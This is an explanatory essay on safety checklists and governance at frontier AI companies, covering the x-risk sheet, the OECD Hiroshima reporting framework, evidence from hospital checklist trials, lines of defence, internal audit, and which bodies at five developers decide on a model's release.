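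Hendrycks and Mazeika state that no single answer on the sheet settles whether work is relevant to reducing existential risk. This is reasonable, since useful work can have drawbacks. Their sheet for adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by attacking it while it learns, has ticks for questions 6 and 8, and they still argue that the method reduces risk. But the sheet also has no score or pass mark, so no combination of answers counts as failing.

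### A completed sheet

One of the five examples covers "Outlier Exposure", a method for anomaly detection, in which a program detects inputs unlike those it normally receives. Training the program on many varied outliers makes it better at detecting kinds that were not in its training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika had developed the method with Thomas Dietterich, so they were assessing their own work.

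They argue that anomaly detection can reveal misuse and unexpected behaviour early, and that their method makes it cheaper. For question 4, they imagine a future in which weapons of mass harm are easy to obtain and a detector flags suspicious activity in time. They also raise two objections to their own work. Totalitarian governments could use anomaly detectors to entrench themselves, and the research might contribute to active learning, a technique in which a model helps choose the examples it learns from. If active learning turned out to be powerful, the work would have sped up progress in AI capabilities generally.

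They ticked only one of the eight boxes, question 13. Under question 15, they explain that they left question 12 unticked despite the concern about active learning because there has been little crossover between the two fields to date and their researchers look for different things.

An author with a stake in the work could slant an answer in its favour here. Question 12 asks whether the work helps research towards general goals, and the authors had just described a way it might. The words "to date" limit the question to effects that have already happened. The authors may well be right to leave the box unticked, but a critic of the method could have ticked it on the same facts.

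The sheet for another of their own projects, a set of text games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, has a clearer example. The team modified a widely used software library to run the experiments faster, and wrote in the sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research". Question 12 lists "Efficiency" as one of its goals, but they left the box empty, arguing that the change was minor and that other tools gave similar gains. On a third sheet, for a mathematical paper on why AI systems might seek power, the answer to question 10 is "N/A", although that question is meant to make authors look for drawbacks.

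The tick for question 13 has a different problem, because its explanation answers question 6 instead. The explanation is that people vary in how well they spot anomalies and that AI could become far better at it, for instance when looking for intruders in large computer networks. This doesn't address the concern behind question 13, that AI systems may get better at spotting anomalies anyway as they become more intelligent.

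A graph in the main part of Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper shows that models which classify photographs more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better, but that researchers can improve detection without improving accuracy. Although the paper recommends measuring both, the sheet requires neither measurement, and question 9 accepts "a sketch, overview, or case". Reporting the change in both the safety measure and general performance would make it much harder for an author to overstate a safety benefit.

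### The box-ticking objection

In an online exchange about safetywashing, one critic compared the sheets to the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before running a study. The critic recalled that most students did what they wanted and adjusted the questionnaire just before the deadline to get faculty approval. The critic also cited a paper on AI forecasting whose sheet listed, as a benefit, that better forecasts would help political leaders make decisions in a turbulent period. The critic had worked on AI forecasting for about two years before giving it up as unimportant for alignment, and thought that at that level of abstraction, one could find a scenario in which almost any AI paper reduces existential risk. If every paper needed a sheet, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim that their work helps.

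An employee of Hendrycks, replying in a personal capacity, granted that people will exploit questionnaires but argued that they exploit blog posts, social influence and vagueness more easily. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could still tell funders that their work matters for safety, and give each funder a different explanation. A sheet would require them to commit to one written explanation that anyone can attack. Researchers whose papers mainly advance capabilities would have to admit it or make a contorted argument in public. The employee proposed requiring sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding, so that other researchers would not feel pressure to pretend their work is about safety.

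A specific claim is easier to challenge than a vague one, as the reply argues. The two flaws in the Outlier Exposure sheet are visible only because the sheet includes written reasons. But someone has to challenge the claims, and the reply concedes that no sheet can help funders who only look at which boxes are ticked. The students' questionnaires failed in the same way, because the faculty apparently approved them without investigating. Both sides argued from experience and example, without data on how researchers fill in sheets when money depends on the result.

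### What a checklist can evaluate

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* encourages companies to use checklists, particularly the x-risk sheet. The review divides risk assessment into three steps: identifying risks, analysing their causes and likelihood, and evaluating whether each is acceptable or needs treatment. It places checklists in the third step. They suit frequent decisions, such as choosing a research project, deciding how to train a model, publishing a result or looking for misuse of a released model. They can also contain decision rules, such as "if X, then do not do Y" or "if Z, consult management".

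The main benefit of a checklist for a large company is that every employee can help evaluate risk while the company controls what they look at. A safety team of 20 cannot sit in on every research decision made by 2,000 people, but it can write the questions that all of them answer. According to the review, checklists should also save time, since people can reuse them, and make staff more aware of risk.

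A checklist depends on the two earlier steps. Its designer can only ask about risks that have already been identified, and even long lists of risks are rarely complete. Google DeepMind's catalogue of risks from language models took 23 authors to write, and the review advises companies never to rely on a single catalogue. Open questions such as "What else could go wrong?" help with unknown risks, but answering them requires more expertise. A designer therefore has to choose between a list that any employee can complete and one that catches more risks.

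Checklists are also poor at finding interactions between parts. The review describes an analysis of an aircraft's brakes, in which the speed signal from the wheels can briefly drop to zero and give two separate controllers a false reading at once. A checklist that only covered whether each controller worked would miss this problem, because both do. Checklists cannot determine how much risk a company should accept, either. A rule like "do not release if the risk is too high" needs a definition of "too high", and the review assumes that the company already has one.

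*Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* "strongly" recommends that companies use catalogues of risks and structured expert forecasts, but only "encourages" checklists. It warns that annoyed employees may ignore checklists or fill them in superficially. GovAI's summary of the paper adds that all ten techniques it reviews, even used together, will not be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI. Companies cannot easily copy a checklist from an existing AI standard either, because most such standards predate general-purpose systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

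### A questionnaire for whole companies

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, launched a questionnaire about how organisations follow the code. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections, and all but one required free-text answers. The topics included how a company tests whether a model is ready to leave development, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether its projects support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, while at most a small part of the questionnaire concerned existential risk.

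*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, but Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not. Three respondents had fewer than ten employees, and one was a preparatory school in South Korea. The paper's table of submissions lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10.

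Most answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) only refer the reader to a section of the company's website. Bogen and colleagues found this common among large companies and point out that web pages change, so a reader may later be unable to tell what a company reported in a given year. Anthropic's answer about staff training is more useful. In it, Anthropic states that all staff learn about the company's safety framework when they join, hear updates at company-wide meetings, and acknowledge security and privacy policies every year. An auditor could check each of these statements. The answer doesn't mention whether anyone tests what the staff have learned.

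Bogen and colleagues found that most answers in the 24 reports were general and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and they described red teaming without giving error rates or other results. The researchers attribute this partly to the wording of the questions, because an organisation can answer "Does your organization do X?" with little more than a yes. They suggest asking instead how independent the safety team is from the product teams, who decides in high-risk situations, how staff escalate a concern, and what the board oversees. They also want reports to disclose which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and what the auditor found.

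Nobody routinely checks whether the answers are true. The respondent attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff will check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they will not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list if it turns out to have acted out of line with its report. Since OECD staff don't look for discrepancies, a journalist, researcher or employee would presumably have to find one first. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate.

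In May, the OECD (2026) launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which more than 50 organisations pledged to complete, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. The form marks which questions suit model developers and which suit organisations that only use models. It combines open questions with lists of practices to tick. The ticks make reports easier to compare, but a company that spent two days on internal red teaming can tick the same box as one that spent six months. Companies look better with more ticks, whereas an author filling in the x-risk sheet looks better with fewer. On either form, a misleading answer has no consequences for whoever gave it unless someone exposes it.

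Question 2.A is a clear improvement. In answering it, a company states who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence they need, who must sign off and which safeguards must be in place first. Outsiders can use a full answer to hold the company accountable. But the form sets no minimum standard, so a company could answer completely by stating that its chief executive decides based on whatever evidence seems relevant.

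### The design choices

Both instruments leave gaps that a company writing its own checklist would have to fill. It should first decide what the checklist will assess. In the first round of Hiroshima reports, 13 organisations described company-wide practice, 10 mixed this with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. The choice matters because a company can truthfully say "we use outside red teams" even if none has tested the model it is about to release. A checklist used for release decisions should therefore cover a single model, or even a single version of it.

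Yes/no questions are quick to answer, and the answers are easy to compare. Open questions bring out more detail but also let people avoid answering directly. A designer can combine them by asking for a yes or no and then for evidence, such as a dated document, a number or the name of the person responsible. The evidence should show what the developer has already done, because a plan to hire a red team doesn't show that any testing has taken place.

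The people who know a piece of work best usually have the most to gain from favourable checklist answers. Outlier Exposure is one example. These people probably have to fill in the checklist anyway, because nobody else has the facts, so the choice of verifier matters more. Internal auditors can see confidential records, while outside auditors are more credible to the public, though how much they can confirm depends on their access.

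Next, the designer must decide what a "no" answer triggers. If it triggers nothing, the checklist is only a record. If it automatically cancels a release worth billions of dollars, those involved have a strong reason to find a way to answer "yes". A middle course is to refer the decision to someone more senior, who must give written reasons for going ahead. The checklist should also specify who can grant exceptions. NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle's booster joint formally barred launches, but a single manager could waive it.

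Finally, someone has to keep the checklist up to date. The GovAI review recommends revising checklists when new risks appear, and the second Hiroshima form includes questions about AI agents, which take actions on their own. The review also recommends keeping checklists as short as possible. If a company only adds items, staff will end up rushing through the list. The company should finalise the wording before it starts testing a model, or someone may drop an item that the model is about to fail.

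### Making "has a safety culture" checkable

Suppose a draft checklist contains the yes/no item "The company has a safety culture". Every company will answer yes, and no auditor could prove any of them wrong. To improve the item, the designer has to pick one part of safety culture that produces evidence an auditor can check, such as what happens when an employee reports a problem.

| Choice | Vague item | Checkable item |
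|---|---|---|
| Unit | The whole company, at no particular time | Safety concerns that staff raised in writing about one model in the year before its release |
| Question | Does the company have a safety culture? | What share of the concerns got a written answer within 14 days from someone with the power to act? |
| Evidence | None | The dated log of concerns and answers |
| Who fills it in | Anyone | The manager who keeps the log |
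| Who verifies | Nobody | Internal auditors, who compare 20 random entries with the original messages and talk to the people who raised the concerns |
| What a bad answer triggers | Nothing | Below 90%, the release waits until the board decides in writing |
| Updating | None | A review every six months and after any serious incident |

The thresholds are only illustrative. Under them, if staff raised 400 concerns and 310 got an answer in time, the share would be 77.5% and the decision would go to the board. The auditors' sample can be small. If a tenth of the answers in the log were fake, a random sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one fake.

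Had the new item applied to Challenger, an honestly kept log would have shown the unanswered memos about the booster joint years before the accident. It would probably have missed the dispute on the eve of the launch, which lasted only hours. To catch a dispute like that, the checklist needs another item: "Has anyone responsible for testing this model advised against releasing it? If so, attach their statement in their own words, with confirmation that the person making the final decision has read it."

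Managers could still game the log. The easiest way to reach 100% is to discourage people from writing concerns down, so the checklist should count a nearly empty log as a bad sign, just as high-reliability organisations do with a quiet period. An anonymous survey could show whether staff had kept concerns to themselves. A manager could also meet the deadline by replying to every message with "Thank you, we have noted this", so the auditors would have to read the sampled replies and judge whether they dealt with the problem.

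## Do checklists make organisations safer?

The best evidence on whether checklists prevent harm comes from hospitals, where deaths and infections happen often enough to measure. The evidence is mixed, and the reasons are useful to anyone writing a checklist for an AI company.

### Three hospital studies

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. A surgical team goes through them aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are physical steps, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the cut and counting the sponges at the end. Others make people talk to one another. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon goes over the critical steps and the expected blood loss.

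*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist at eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. It compared 3,733 patients operated on before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 operated on afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

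These are large effects for something each hospital introduced within a month. But the study had no control group, so other changes between the two periods could have caused part of the fall. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to make this less likely. They could not rule out the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is observing them.

The results from individual hospitals also leave it unclear how the checklist worked. The researchers tracked six safety steps for every patient. At one hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of patients and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as you would expect if the checklist stopped staff forgetting steps. At another, staff carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. That improvement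 may have come from something the researchers did not track, such as the introductions and briefings, or it may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

Three years earlier, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, reported an even larger improvement. They studied 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, and tracked infections from central venous catheters, which are tubes that end in or near the heart. Staff had to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. The mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

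The checklist was only one part of the programme, although people sometimes credit this success to it alone, as *Explaining Matching Michigan* points out. Staff also kept the supplies together on a cart, discussed every day which catheters could come out, and regularly saw their own unit's infection figures. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, each team included a senior manager. If a doctor skipped a step, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency.

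The researchers also wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, which staff needed to follow the checklist's item on cleaning the skin. When the project began, only 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the letter, 64% stocked it on their catheter carts.

Pronovost and colleagues did not measure which part of the programme reduced infections. They also couldn't assign units at random, because every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Later studies with control groups suggest that the effect was probably real, according to *Explaining Matching Michigan*. In one randomised trial elsewhere, infections in hospitals using the programme fell faster than the general trend. From 2009 to 2011, England tried to repeat the result and infections fell by 60%, although *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units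 in England* notes that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported them.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

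The checklists may still have had some effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the observed difference was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But a study this large would almost certainly have detected a fall like the one in the original eight hospitals, where the death rate nearly halved.

### Trials and reviews

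A randomised trial makes it easier to separate a checklist's effect from the effects of other changes. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the WHO checklist in an order decided by drawing lots. Specialties still waiting for it served as controls.

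Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5% when staff completed the whole checklist, a drop of 8.4 percentage points. Across all operations after adoption, including those where staff skipped some or all of the checklist, the drop was 7.5 points. The smaller figure is fairer, because teams may be most likely to skip a checklist when an operation is already going badly. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance. The mix of operations also differed, with far more orthopaedic surgery after adoption, but the drop in complications remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

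A larger trial in Brazil was less encouraging. Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention with Daily Round Checklists*, randomly assigned 118 intensive care units to continue usual care or to use a daily checklist, set goals for each patient and have someone prompt the doctors about them. About a third of patients died in both groups, and the odds of death were practically the same after adjustment for how ill they were. Catheter infections didn't fall significantly either. But staff in the checklist units gave better ratings to teamwork and the safety climate. This matters for AI companies that judge their safety culture by surveying employees, because the ratings improved without any detectable effect on deaths.

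Reviews that pool many studies favour the surgical checklist, but mostly on weak evidence. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three such reviews. All three found lower rates of death and complications, with roughly a quarter fewer deaths. Most of the underlying studies were observational, and González Mariño rated confidence in all three reviews as "critically low". Individual studies can also show mixed results. In an American study listed in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the rates for six other kinds of surgery did not change significantly, and neither did deaths.

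The surgical checklist probably reduces complications when staff use it properly. Its effect on deaths is uncertain, and likely much smaller than the first study suggested.

### Why the results differ

The three main surgical studies differed in how hospitals adopted the checklist and how anyone knew that staff were using it.

| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|---|
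| Comparison | Before and after | Before and after | Specialties adopting in random order |
| Adoption | Pilot sites with a local leader and managers' support | Ministry required public reporting | Invited specialties, with standard lectures |
| Evidence of use | Staff did all six tracked steps for 57% of patients | Hospitals reported at least 98% use after June 2010 | Staff completed the whole checklist in 73% of operations |
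| Relative fall in complications | 36% | 1% (not significant) | 42% with the whole checklist |

Ontario's hospitals reported the highest checklist use and had the smallest benefit. One explanation is that staff ticked items without doing them. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, thought the near-perfect figures were unlikely to be true. The hospitals reported their own figures, and the results were public.

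Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed only 39% of checklists after they became mandatory. The odds of death fell sharply for patients with a complete checklist and did not fall for the rest. Urbach and colleagues attribute much of this difference to selection, which makes it weaker evidence that completing the checklist saves lives. A team fighting to save a patient has less time for paperwork, so a dangerous operation can lead to an incomplete checklist, as well as the other way round.

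Ontario also had less room for improvement, because about 61% of its procedures did not involve a hospital stay, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study. This can't be the whole explanation, since deaths among Ontario's inpatients did not fall significantly either. Measurement may explain some of the difference in complications. Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which are worse at capturing complications than the trained data collectors in the earlier study, but this matters much less for deaths.

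Training is another possible explanation. According to Urbach and colleagues, apart from the original study, the only studies that found similarly large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training or a much broader safety system. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special programme or education. If training explains the difference, its quality must have mattered more than whether hospitals provided it.

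Urbach suggested another reason in HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*: a government had imposed the checklist without winning over the hospitals. This is plausible, but Urbach's data give it little support, because hospitals that adopted checklists early, and were presumably keener, did no better than those that waited.

The power to stop work may matter most for AI companies. In the Michigan programme, nurses could stop a procedure if a step was skipped. Without that power, a nurse who notices a skipped step can only record it or argue with someone more senior. No study here isolated the effect of this power, so the case for it rests on this reasoning and on the success of the Michigan programme as a whole.

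In aviation, too, it is hard to separate the effect of checklists from that of other safety measures. Pilots have used checklists for decades, and people in the industry say they are "written in blood" because items are often added only after a disaster. But airlines also have flight recorders, accident investigators and legal protection for people who report mistakes. Their good safety record is evidence that these measures work in combination, but it is weak evidence of what a checklist would achieve in a company without the others.

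### Evidence from AI companies

There is much less evidence for AI, and most of it covers opinions about checklists rather than their effects. In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with people who build AI systems to design an AI fairness checklist. These practitioners worried about checklists imposed from above. Their worry fits the experience in Ontario, but the study did not test whether the checklist made any system fairer.

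Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, found little research on whether documentation improves safety, despite many competing formats for describing datasets and models. Their main claim is that good scores for a model, or good paperwork about it, do not make the system around it safe. The AUC in the title is a common score for how well a model tells two kinds of cases apart.

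Kroll and colleagues argue that companies cannot introduce a safety culture ready-made, because culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. Culture affects which actions staff regard as legitimate, but staff still have to take those actions. For instance, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but the decision will stand only if the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a crash. Otherwise, staff have to argue the point again with every warning, and the junior person usually loses.

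They apply the same reasoning to checklists, which they think work best for identifying and communicating risks. In computing, people often treat checklists as a test to pass instead. Documentation can then become a ritual that satisfies a rule without reducing any risk, and a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none because it makes the important facts harder to find.

Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, is an example of an organisation that carried out a check and then undermined it. The bank's risk department ran a stress test, which showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bonds. The department responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank could truthfully have ticked a checklist item that asked "Have we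 run a stress test?"

Appointing an official critic can fail in a similar way. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member played devil's advocate. This had limited effect when the others saw the dissent as insincere or as part of the procedure. They want critics to be independent, protected from retaliation, and able to get information and influence decisions.

Kroll and colleagues' most useful positive example is site reliability engineering, a discipline for keeping large internet services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a service exceeds this "error budget", the normal response is to delay new features. Leaders can usually override the limit, but doing so has drawbacks for them, including a written review. This is close to a checklist with a consequence attached, and it exists at companies that also build AI. It works partly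 because outages are frequent, easy to measure and bad for business. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulation.

One weakness of the paper is that it draws mainly on disasters, so it mostly leaves out organisations that had the same rushed schedules and ignored warnings but no disaster. Its argument is also hard to test, because if every practice works only inside a good safety culture, any failure can be taken as proof that the culture was bad. Michigan is at least a partial counterexample, because its programme included work on safety culture and infections fell within three months. However, the Michigan units had volunteered, so they may already have had much of the necessary culture.

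Kroll and colleagues also reject the focus on existential risk and want attention on the harms AI is causing now. Their objection to empty paperwork doesn't depend on that view. If anything, an empty safety ritual is more dangerous when the harm it is meant to prevent has never happened, because there are no bad results to reveal that it doesn't work.

### How far the comparison with surgery holds

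Surgeons perform well over 200 million operations a year, and many of the steps are the same each time. Researchers know that giving antibiotics late leads to infections, and they can count infections to see whether a checklist helps. Someone writing a checklist to prevent AI catastrophe has no proven causes to work from, and because no such catastrophe has happened, researchers can't measure whether the checklist makes one less likely.

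A simple trial of a surgical checklist needs about 3,600 operations with the checklist and 3,600 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%. If all frontier AI developers together released 50 models a year, they would take 144 years to release 7,200 models. A catastrophe should also be far rarer than a death in surgery, so a trial with AI releases would take even longer.

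Checklists would still help AI developers in some of the ways they help surgeons. They can stop people forgetting steps they already know are important. OpenAI's sign-flip accident, in which a model trained overnight on a reversed reward, supports adding two routine items, running a short test of the reward before the full training run and naming the person who will watch the run overnight. But these items are easy to write only because the accident has happened.

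Using checklists to make people talk may transfer better to AI development, because it does not require a complete list of the causes of failure. Before a release, the testers, the security staff and the people who will monitor the model could each tell the decision-maker what worries them most, much as the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses do before the first cut. Kroll and colleagues also describe the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. This makes it easier to voice doubts that might otherwise sound disloyal. The exercise can still become a formality, particularly if the release date is already fixed.

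The benefit of keeping a written record also carries over to AI, although nobody would be left to learn from it after human extinction. After a smaller accident or a near miss, the record can show who knew about a problem, what they decided and what evidence they had. Kroll and colleagues want this kind of traceability, and compare it to the design files that engineers keep for physical systems. The record is only useful if people write it while they are making the decision, because one written afterwards will mostly show what they wish they had considered.

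A completed checklist can indicate that risk is low in a hospital, but the same inference does not hold for an AI developer. A hospital can compare its complication rates before and after adopting a checklist, and can look for items that make no difference. An AI developer can't do this for catastrophes, so it may keep useless items for years and never discover that a crucial one is missing.

Developers could at least test their checklists on smaller and more frequent failures. A company with 20 research teams could introduce a checklist to one team after another in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with their specialties, and count skipped tests, training runs with the wrong settings and computer permissions that someone forgot to revoke. This would show whether the checklist reduces ordinary mistakes, but not whether fewer ordinary mistakes mean a lower risk of catastrophe. The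 Brazilian trial is a reason not to assume that they do, because some aspects of care improved but deaths did not fall.

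## Who inside an AI company checks safety, and who can stop a release?

When a decision goes to someone more senior because of a bad checklist answer, the outcome depends on who that person is and what they stand to gain from the release. Banks address this problem by dividing responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the "three lines".

The first line of defence is the people whose work creates the risk, such as a bank's lending staff, who are responsible for lending prudently. The second line is specialists who set lending limits, check whether the lenders keep to them and challenge doubtful loans. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

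At a frontier AI developer, the researchers who train a model might also test it for dangerous capabilities. A risk team outside their department would decide which tests they must run and which results are too dangerous, and would question their conclusions. Internal auditors would later check a few past releases to see whether the researchers ran the tests, whether anyone changed the limits after seeing the results, and whether the board heard about any disputes.

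The lines-of-defence model works only if the lines stay separate, and at an AI company they can easily overlap. The people who best understand a new AI model's dangers may be the safety researchers who built its safeguards. If they also decide whether the safeguards are good enough, the company has no second line for that decision. A separate risk department can fail too, as Silicon Valley Bank's did when it changed its assumptions after a stress test produced unwelcome results.

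The chief risk officer runs the second line. The officer assesses overall risk across the company, proposes how much to accept, and objects when a plan exceeds the limit. For example, the officer should notice if the company is about to release a model that is unusually good at hacking in the same month it cuts the team monitoring for misuse.

How much weight an officer's objection carries depends largely on who sets their pay and who can dismiss them. An officer who answers only to the chief executive has to oppose the person who controls their career, and the board may hear only the chief executive's side of the dispute. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, therefore recommends that a bank's board approve the appointment and dismissal of its chief risk officer, and that the bank publicly disclose any dismissal.

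### The risk officer who lost the argument

In a short story by Hendrycks and colleagues, a chief risk officer objects, loses and resigns. Different controls might have helped at different points in the story.

The problem begins when the company creates the officer's post only to satisfy a regulator. If the board had written down the officer's powers before filling the post, everyone would have known whether the officer could block a release or only comment on it.

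The officer in the story warns that the safeguards are too weak but reluctantly signs off when the other executives disagree, so the officer might not have used a veto. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a real case in which people who could have blocked a decision consented to it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships were dropping depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact. Its captain and political officer both had to consent before the crew could launch a nuclear torpedo, and both did. The launch didn't happen because the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain against it.

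A second signature adds little when both signers are under the same pressure. A private meeting before the decision with directors who don't work for the company would probably have helped the risk officer more.

The hacker's failed attack on a bank was the best chance to change course, but the chief executive treated this near miss as a success. Internal auditors could have investigated and told the board whether the safeguards had stopped the attack or the bank had been lucky.

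To support the request for a delay, the officer needed an existing rule, such as one that held back the next model until the company had fixed whatever the attack exposed. Without one, the officer had to show that the next model was dangerous, while the chief executive only had to point out that nothing terrible had happened yet.

After the resignation, only outsiders could have intervened, because any replacement would have known what happens to people who object. But outsiders never learned why the officer left, because the officer had signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to criticise the company.

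Most of these controls depend on the board. If the directors share the chief executive's optimism or owe their seats to the chief executive, they will probably side against the officer anyway.

### Designing an internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how the third line might work at a frontier AI developer. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board would approve it. Audits would focus on the areas of greatest risk rather than cover each department in turn. The auditors would work separately from the product and safety teams and receive no extra pay when a model is released.

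The paper distinguishes three things they could audit.

| Subject | Example question | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do? | Examines the source of the danger directly | Findings go out of date quickly, and the work needs scarce experts |
| The systems around the model | Would the monitoring team notice misuse and stop it? | Tests controls in real use, with established methods from computer security | Doesn't show how dangerous the model is |
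| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Costs least, and findings last longest | Can find good paperwork while technical controls are failing |

The credit-reporting company Equifax illustrates the last weakness. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but in 2017 it left known security flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them.

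A developer with no internal audit should probably start by auditing its governance. Auditors could discover from interviews and meeting records that a model had been released without a required safety sign-off, and they wouldn't need access to the model.

Choosing who checks safety involves a trade-off between knowledge and independence. Employees know how the company works and can keep sensitive information inside it, but outsiders may think the company is just checking its own work. Auditors recruited from a safety team may have to examine controls they helped design, unless the company makes them wait before auditing those controls. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it may also sell consulting to the company, and the company has to share sensitive information with it.

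Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

The auditors' access limits how strong their conclusions can be. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to decide. Written procedures show how a control is meant to work, but auditors need interviews and incident records to find out whether anyone follows them. In the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, audits found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. The paper suggests supervised sessions with time limits for the most sensitive material, which includes system logs, unpublished test results and the model's weights. If a company refuses access even on those terms, the auditors should state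 that they can offer only limited assurance.

Timing audits is harder. Companies across industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but according to the paper, major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so about three could come out between audits. Auditing everything every quarter would take staff away from safety work. The paper recommends combining annual audits with automated checks on some systems and extra reviews after incidents. A quick review takes six to eight weeks, so auditors who started promptly after the fictional bank attack could have reported before the next model came out.

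Jonas Schuett, who led the GovAI survey, argued in 2024 that internal audit at frontier AI developers could give a board assurance about risks that tests of models don't cover, and that auditors could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Gomez and colleagues take up the practical questions. They partly answer two difficulties Schuett raised, since outside specialists can supply missing expertise and a selective timetable reduces delays to releases. They offer less on a third, which is how to keep auditors independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

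Neither proposal reports a trial inside an AI company, and the paper's ratings of cost and friction are judgements. Internal auditors can't stop a release themselves, because if they took part in the decision, they would later have to audit their own judgement. They can only inform the board, so a developer that wants someone to be able to stop a release has to give that power to the second line or the directors.

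### Who decides at five companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares developers' published arrangements as of early June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The table combines the index's findings with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rules.

| Company | Who advises on a release | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision | Audit in the safety framework |
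|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, other staff and usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and a separate trust must approve in one situation | Yearly outside review of procedure |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | Outside audits of security |
| Google DeepMind | No specific committee named | An unnamed "governance function" | Not stated | None described |
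| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Board oversees compliance, but its power over releases is not stated | None described |
| xAI | No body named | Not stated | No body named | None described |

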